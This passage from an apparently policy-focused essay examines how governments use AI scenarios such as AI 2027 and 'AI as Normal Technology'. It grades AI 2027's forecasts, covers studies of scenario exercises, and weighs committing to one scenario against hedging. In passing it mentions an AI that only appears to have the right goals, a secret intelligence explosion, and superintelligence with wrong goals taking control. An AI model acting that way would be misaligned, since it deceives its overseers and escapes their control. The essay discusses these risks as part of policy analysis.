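Before and after the workshop at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money and deciding on the projects later. The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65 per cent before the workshop to 50 per cent afterwards, while the share for a more flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

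This result is only limited encouragement for a government that wants to keep its options open. The experts had just discussed which investments held up in every scenario, and the questionnaire told them how flexible each option was, so some may have guessed which answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical test also treated 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Nobody knows whether the flexible choices were better, and the experts may not find out for 30 years. They were also not accountable for their advice.

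In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), Gong, Lempert and colleagues asked people to recommend a strategy for an invented fishery management problem with several goals and great uncertainty. Everyone explored the options with a computer tool, which gave some participants forecasts and others scenarios. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the range of futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases.

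*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Climate Systems Research's project description, shows that the researchers planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, which they counted as the "right" decision. They could do this because they had designed the fishery. In AI policy, there is no known right decision to compare against, and a robust policy is not always the right one. If a government has good evidence that one future is 90 per cent likely, it may do better by relying on that forecast. The experiment suggests that scenarios move people from maximising expected value towards limiting the damage in bad futures, and whether that is an improvement depends on which of the two the government wants.

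Scenario exercises may also change how people make decisions. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, found that participants in four companies moved towards a more intuitive style afterwards. This could help a manager who must act quickly on incomplete evidence, but it would be a drawback in an agency that must justify its decisions in court.

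### How *AI 2027* did in its first year

Another way to judge a scenario is to compare its predictions with what happened. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. For each quantitative prediction, it estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives an overall pace of about 65 per cent and says that most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

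| Measure | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October |
| Lead over the other top American developers | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and for publishing the ones that were. But an outside grader could dispute several of their choices.

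The overall score depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so the authors averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The methods differ because averaging by category gives the compute predictions less weight. For example, if all seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories, all moved at half pace, the average prediction would score 73 per cent, but the average category only 60.

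The authors use categories because they are mostly unsure what AI can do with a given amount of compute. That is sensible, but the choice affects the dates. *AI 2027* has the takeoff to superintelligence running through 2027. If everything after April 2025 happens at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 per cent, it runs from about May 2027 to mid-2028. The authors also expect compute and staff to grow more slowly, and after adjusting for this they get mid-2028 to mid-2030.

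The comparison for METR's time horizons is open to a similar objection. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of the 2025 model, but at 66 per cent of the pace on the original published graph, which contained an error. The corrected version is better for learning about the world, though the original graph is a fairer test of the forecast that readers saw.

The lowest score, 17 per cent, was for AI's effect on the speed of research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, a blog that had reviewed the scenario, one of the scenario's authors says the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of where that effect started. It did so partly because of a METR trial, published after *AI 2027*, in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. To see how such a revision affects the score, suppose forecasters think AI makes research 10 per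 cent faster and expect that to reach 20 per cent within a year. They then learn that the true starting point was 3 per cent, and the year ends at 12. AI's contribution grew by 9 points, close to the predicted 10, but measured from the published starting point it grew by only 2, which would look like a fifth of the predicted pace.

The qualitative grades in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* are less rigorous. Verdicts such as "seems correct" had no fixed criteria, and the paper acknowledges that some of the graded statements were already true when the scenario came out. A reader also objected in the discussion that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment. A system that behaves well may have the right goals or may only appear to have them, and the scenario's ending depends on which is true.

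### What an early score leaves open

Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten reports that it got most things right. It predicted American chip restrictions about a year and a half too late, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. This record is some evidence of skill, but people noticed the scenario because it turned out well. If 100 people had each published a scenario with a 2 per cent chance of doing that well by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 87 per cent.

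It is also harder to learn much about the decisive part of a scenario from its opening. *AI 2027*'s account of 2025 mostly extends existing trends, and many people who reject the rest of the story expected something similar. Suppose a minister gives a 30 per cent chance to the view that AI research will feed on itself. The events of 2025 had, say, a 60 per cent chance of happening if that view is right and a 50 per cent chance if it is wrong. The minister's new estimate should be

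0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.34

or 34 per cent. A year of fairly accurate predictions has barely changed it, because the other view predicted nearly the same events.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the results give some evidence about timelines. But others can expect the same scores and much later dates because they think benchmarks are a weaker guide to real work. Lifland and the company Mechanize disagree in this way.

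One wrong component can also ruin a forecast that is otherwise accurate. A reader discussing the *AI 2027* grades quoted a review of Ajeya Cotra's model of when advanced AI would arrive. According to the review, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much compute that would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year when the true figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. Averaging the scores for the three components would have hidden the error that mattered most.

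The best predictions to grade are those on which rival accounts disagree. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical piece, forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. This is a useful forecast to compare with *AI 2027*, but to grade it, somebody has to decide what "meaningfully" means. If AI is making research twice as fast by then, for example, each side could claim to have been right.

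Sets of scenarios are even harder to score. One of the five versions of *AI 2027* is bound to come true in outline, so the planners who wrote them can't take credit for that. If they had attached probabilities, a grader could compare those with the outcome, but one outcome is weak evidence. Someone who gave the race a 20 per cent chance was not wrong if it happens. Even ten similar questions may be too few. If events that a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance really happen 40 per cent of the time, we would expect four of the ten to happen instead of two, and that difference could easily be luck. A grader can still check whether the set included what happened and whether the plan based on the set held up. The second check is the better test, because anyone who writes enough scenarios can pass the first.

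### Checks for an organiser

An organiser can still find out whether an exercise is changing people's judgement and catch the most common errors in time to correct them.

- Ask participants for their recommendation, their probabilities and their ranges before they see any scenario, and again at the end. If there are enough people, give some of them only the background facts and ask them twice as well. Their answers will show how much changes without scenarios.
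- Ask for the probability of every scenario in a complete set and check that they sum to one. If they don't, let the participants correct them, since scaling everything down equally assumes that they overestimated every scenario to the same degree.
- Ask about the general outcome before the detailed one, and ask for numbers out of 100. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the narrower group the higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when the question was about 100 men, and 11 per cent when they also first estimated how many were over 55.
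- Assign people to scenarios at random and have them score the policies before they see the other scenarios. Then compare the groups' overall recommendations. If these follow the assigned scenarios, the organiser should not ask anyone for a final recommendation until they have worked through the whole set.
- Ask for forecasts of nearer dates before the distant one. The experiments in *Unpacking the Future* found that breaking up the future in this way led professionals to give wider ranges.
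- Choose a few predictions on which the scenarios disagree, and agree in advance how to measure them, how to weigh them and which outsider will do the grading.
- Write down which decision the exercise is meant to inform and check a few months later whether anything changed. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if the information is irrelevant or the organisation has no place for it in its work.

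## When to commit to one scenario and when to hedge

The experiments suggest that working through several scenarios encourages people to hedge, but a government sometimes does better to pick one and prepare for it properly.

### The case for commitment

Money should go to the scenario where it is expected to achieve the most, which may not be the most likely one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) distinguishes a scenario's probability from its leverage, meaning how much a given strategy would achieve if that scenario happened. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast AI progress has a 20 per cent chance and slow progress 80 per cent. A billion spent preparing for fast progress would cut the risk of catastrophe in that scenario by 4 percentage points, while a billion spent preparing for slow progress would cut the risk in that scenario by 0.5. On average,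 preparing for fast progress cuts the risk by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points and preparing for slow progress cuts it by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the money should go to preparing for fast progress even though it is less likely.

Even when the stakes are high, spending may have little effect. If fast AI arrives so soon that the billion achieves only 1 point, the first figure falls to 0.2 and the slow world becomes the better investment.

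Some measures also do almost nothing until they are nearly complete. A company that protects its model files against criminals but not against foreign spies will still lose them to a rival state. If a government has 10 billion, and each of two programmes needs 8 billion to work at all, neither will work if the money is split evenly.

The time to act may pass before the evidence arrives. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he fears the world could go from basically normal to being under a superintelligence's control in a year or two, which even a nimble and competent government would find hard to handle. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated the rise in cases and expected the worst, while "base-raters"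 distrusted the extrapolation because the world usually doesn't change that fast. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on their best guess at the time. It chose this example with hindsight, and it also mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Even so, a problem that keeps doubling gets much harder to handle while governments wait for certainty.

Measures that suit every scenario may be too weak for the worst one. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin doesn't know whether superintelligence is near, so he supports work that is worth doing either way, such as secure hardware, defences against pandemics and reliable food supplies. Zvi agrees that this work is worthwhile but thinks it would not be enough if superintelligence came. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander makes a similar complaint about proposals to regulate a little more or to react to events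 as they arise. He argues that a government needs to know what it is aiming for before it can regulate or react.

### The case against commitment

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have been too unstable to rely on heavily. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* points out that, over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years until AGI to about five. It argues that most people should stop trying to decide whether the short or the long forecasts are right. A law that takes three years to pass and stays in force for twenty should not depend on a forecast that shifts by years from one budget to the next.

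Betting on the wrong scenario can do harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it expected criminals to use the software and wanted to be able to read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption.

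A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same point about AI, arguing that if governments had slowed it down ten years ago, biologists would not have AlphaFold, which has greatly helped medical research. Another reader replied that there was no need to slow down such a narrow system. That is true in principle, but AlphaFold uses the same general technique as the systems people fear, and the first reader doubted that any slowdown would have been precise enough to spare it.

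Some mistakes are also permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can copy them, so nobody can withdraw them. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if waiting keeps the options open. It can also be a reason to act early, because a government could not undo the arrival of a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

Hedging can bring a competitive advantage. RAND argues that a country that loses the initial race to advanced AI could still end up ahead if the early leaders suffer damaging disruption and it adopts AI later but manages the risks better.

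The choice also depends on who is making it. A research group can reasonably focus on one scenario if others are covering the rest, whereas a government is responsible for all of them. *Broad Timelines* claims that professionals working on the AI transition already hedge strongly against an early arrival. If so, the next person to join them may do more good by preparing for a late one. One reader who quoted this claim in a discussion thought the existing effort was unbalanced in another way, with too much work on alignment and too little on buying time.

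### Superintelligence or normal technology

The best-known rival to *AI 2027*'s view of the future is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (not the Narayanan at CSET). The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity or the internet did, but gradually, because organisations are slow to trust new tools with important work. They worry most about people using AI for their own ends, whether in terrorism and cyberattacks or in business practices that make society more unequal.

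The two futures call for opposite policies on who may hold powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for limits such as licences for developers, bans on open models and export controls. These limits look attractive if superintelligence is coming, because a government can watch a few developers more easily than thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, the same limits would weaken society's resilience, or its capacity to deal with harm.

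They give several reasons against restricting access to AI models. When thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines running Microsoft Windows. Defenders lose tools for finding holes in their systems, while determined attackers can train their own models. Only the staff of a few companies can study the best models closely enough for safety research. Above all, a government that relies on keeping models scarce may neglect the defences it will need when one leaks. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so spam filters and secure browsers do more against fraud than limits on the model.

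In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the economy but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary government action. They reply that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best ones, so nonproliferation provides only months of delay. Enforcing it for longer would take ever stricter controls, first on open models and then on paid access and research. They do not oppose every restriction. They say testing before release can give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest measure.

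The estimate of a few months is important to their argument, but it is less secure than it sounds because it covers only publicly available models, and the companies' unreleased ones may be further ahead. Even a few months might help a hospital or power company a good deal if it uses the time to repair its systems.

#### Choosing policy when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the disagreement between the camps to last, and they do not think governments can compromise between the two policies. A compromise could easily combine the faults of both. Suppose a government licenses large developers but lets anyone publish a model just below the licensing threshold. The licences could reduce competition, while the published models would still spread beyond anyone's control.

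They also reject using expected value to choose policies. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and no precise model of how one would happen, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. It is also uncertain whether a given policy would raise or lower the risk. Nonproliferation, for example, might make a catastrophe more likely. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the main assumptions behind them turn out to be false. This is close to the rule of choosing a policy that is good enough in every scenario. They add that a government should avoid restricting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

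Three of Narayanan and Kapoor's four groups of resilience policies are easy to justify with or without superintelligence. They cover the government's technical expertise, the foundations of democracy, such as a free press, and practical protections, such as early warning systems and accident reporting. The fourth group includes publishing open models and having several regulators compete. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these measures could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously while preparing to change course.

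The fourth group of policies fails their own test because it does harm if their main assumption is false, which makes it a bet on normal technology. A government could merge its regulators again if it changed its mind, but it could not recall a published model.

The AI Futures Project criticizes how Narayanan and Kapoor treat probability. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (AI disastrously pursuing the wrong goals) a speculative risk, because the true risk may be zero and research might settle the question, but they do not put nuclear war in that category. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On Metaculus, the middle half of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent. No one has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to take that danger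 seriously.

This is a good objection to the category, and being unsure of a risk is no reason to treat it as zero. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite do that, since they would fund research and warning systems that are useful in either future. The dispute matters most for expensive restrictions, which are hard to justify without some estimate of how likely the danger is.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to the AI Futures Project on open models than they seem. The AI Futures Project says it does not want to ban open models while leaving AI companies alone, and it expects the companies' own models to become dangerous first. It describes Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75 per cent allies.

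### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025 some members of both camps attended a two-day workshop at CSET, where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised when they couldn't. In November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen from one camp and Narayanan and Kapoor from the other published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft.

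The statement depends on the idea of "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Everyone agreed that AI would be a more or less normal technology until then, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They all thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed on a good deal of policy:

- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test their models during and after training.
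- Employees who report dangers need better legal protection.
- Governments need their own experts to follow what the industry is doing.
- Today's AI systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- The spread of ordinary AI through the economy is generally good.
- Governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which would be dangerous.

They still disagreed about how strong AGI could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build it in the laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. *AI 2027* expects automated research to get there much faster. It also expects other controls to fail as AI becomes superhuman unless somebody solves alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in those controls. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for strong AGI,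 between two and four years later than their medians in April. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Agreement between such different people is a good reason to adopt the measures on the list. But the list leaves out the measures on which the two futures conflict, such as limits on training or on open models. The agreed measures also work as a hedge only if they are carried out, and Kapoor and Narayanan report that they had led to no concrete action by the US federal government.

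Both camps expect much the same events over the next few years, so waiting will do little to show which is right. The signatories said they were working on measurements that would. One possible signpost is recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better versions of itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the statement that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up points toward recursive self-improvement but is far from proof of it.

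### Is it cheaper to be wrong about slow AI?

One Astral Codex Ten reader guessed that supporters of Plan A, who favor early action, would respond to this uncertainty by saying that it is probably better to mishandle a world where AI develops slowly than one where it develops quickly. Another reader thought that slowing down in the slow world would mostly mean living for a few more years with problems society already tolerates.

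Whether this is right depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance of fast AI, r the amount by which a measure reduces the chance of catastrophe in that case, L the loss from a catastrophe, and C the cost of the measure if AI is slow. Ignoring its cost in the fast world, the measure is worth adopting if

p × r × L > (1 − p) × C

Suppose p is 10 per cent and r is 10 percentage points. The catastrophe then has to be at least 90 times as bad as the cost (0.9 / 0.01). If the measure costs the world 2 per cent of its output each year for ten years, a total of a fifth of a year's output, the catastrophe has to be worse than losing 18 years' output. Most people would say that human extinction is worse than that.

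If p is only 1 per cent and r is 1 percentage point, the catastrophe has to be 9,900 times as bad as the cost, or worse than losing about 2,000 years' output. Someone who counts only people alive today might well think it isn't that bad. Informed people hold views as far apart as these, so the argument is convincing for cheap measures but doesn't settle whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Zvi, who expects superintelligence soon, also doubts that the benefits of a plan like Plan A would obviously outweigh its costs in a world without superintelligence.

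If L has no limit, the argument can justify any cost, however small p and r are. Counting every person who might ever live can make L that large. The same reasoning would then support both halting AI, because it might kill everyone, and racing ahead, because AI might prevent a plague that otherwise would. With stakes that large, the decision depends entirely on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

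One remedy is to count extreme harms on both sides. Readers of Astral Codex Ten worried that officials sent to find illegal data centres would raid the wrong people, and that whoever controlled the limits on AI could use them to create scarcity and profit from it. Suppose that if AI is slow, the measure has a chance q of leading to a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The size of the loss then cancels out, and the condition becomes

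p × r > (1 − p) × q

If p and r are again 10 per cent, q must be below about 1.1 per cent to justify the measure. Someone who puts the danger of tyranny at 2 per cent should therefore reject it, however terrible extinction would be.

The other remedy is to require evidence for p and r that doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. A measured speed-up in AI research qualifies, because the measurement could have come out differently. Almost any danger is possible, so the mere possibility of a catastrophe doesn't qualify.

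### Five questions

A government can use five questions to decide whether a measure deserves an early commitment.

1. Probability: would the measure still be worth its cost if the scenario were only as likely as informed sceptics think?
2. Stakes: how much would the measure achieve in that scenario, and what is the worst it could do in the others?
3. Divisibility: would half of the measure bring roughly half of the benefit?
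4. Reversibility: could the government undo the measure, and could it undo the result of not having acted?
5. Warning time: will clear evidence arrive early enough to prepare the measure afterwards?

The case for commitment is strong when the measure is worth its cost even at the probability a sceptic would give the scenario, does tolerable harm in other scenarios, works only if it is nearly complete, can be stopped, and would come too late if the government waited. If the measure is divisible, the government can begin with part of it. If a warning will come in time, the government can prepare and wait, which is the approach of radical optionality. A serious enough harm in other scenarios can rule out a measure that does well on the other conditions.

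The table applies the questions to a crash programme to develop the technology that inspectors would need under an AI treaty, a ban on publishing powerful open models, and an immediate international limit on AI training. The entries are judgements.

| Question | Inspection technology | Ban on open models | Immediate limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Worth it even at very low odds | Depends on the odds | Depends heavily on the odds |
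| Stakes | Could make a treaty possible, with little harm otherwise | Could keep dangerous AI from spreading, but concentrates power | Could prevent a catastrophe, but delays useful AI and invites abuse |
| Divisible? | Only partly, since both sides have to trust the whole system | Yes, by model and by length of delay | Barely, since all the leading countries have to join |
| Reversible? | Yes, by ending the funding | The ban is, but publication isn't | Only in part, since the lost years are gone and the new powers may stay |
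| Warning in time? | Probably not | Often, if testers see each model first | Unclear |
| Result | Commit | Delay releases case by case | Prepare, and agree on triggers |

The inspection programme is worth funding as a bet. Suppose it costs $2 billion, and there is a 5 per cent chance that dangerous AI is near and the leading governments want a treaty. Suppose also that, in that case, having the technology ready would cut the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. The programme then lowers the overall risk by 0.25 percentage points, which would be worth $250 billion even if a catastrophe cost only one year of world output, roughly $100 trillion. The programme would still be worth more than it costs if both of the invented percentages were ten times too high, and this argument does not assume that the stakes are unlimited.

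Funding this work now is still a bet, because most of the money would be wasted if AI remained a normal technology or the governments never negotiated. The work would probably take longer than any warning allows, so the government can't wait for a warning before starting. But with so few specialists available, extra money may not speed the work up much.

A government does not need a general ban on open models, because it can delay individual models instead. Testers could examine each powerful model before publication. If the model helps attackers, they could hold it back for a few months while hospitals, banks and power companies use it to find their own weaknesses. When the tests are inconclusive, a short delay is safer because the government can end it later. Each delay should expire automatically, or a series of them could turn into the ban that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. The delays will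 achieve much less if foreign developers publish equally capable models.

Committing to an immediate limit on training is not yet justified, mainly because of the harm it would do if the scenario is wrong. Zvi says that adopting Plan A, or something equally disruptive, would be "a very large mistake" if superintelligence was not coming before 2050. Buterin suggests that the two camps agree in advance on events that would make both much more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or a super-pandemic. One Astral Codex Ten reader who is sceptical about superintelligence promised to support some international agreements if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10 per cent or unemployment above 20 per cent, or did something like develop a biological weapon. Both camps can accept if-then commitments like these without settling their disagreement.

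Zvi doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, since people have rushed past earlier warnings with little thought. The proposed triggers may also come too late. A company could automate its own research well before unemployment reached 20 per cent, and by then a limit on training might no longer help. A better trigger would be a large and lasting rise in the speed of AI research, measured by outsiders with access to the companies. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept self-improvement as evidence against their view, so both camps might agree to this trigger. In the meantime, the government could draft the treaty, and the inspection programme would shorten the delay between the trigger and an enforceable limit.
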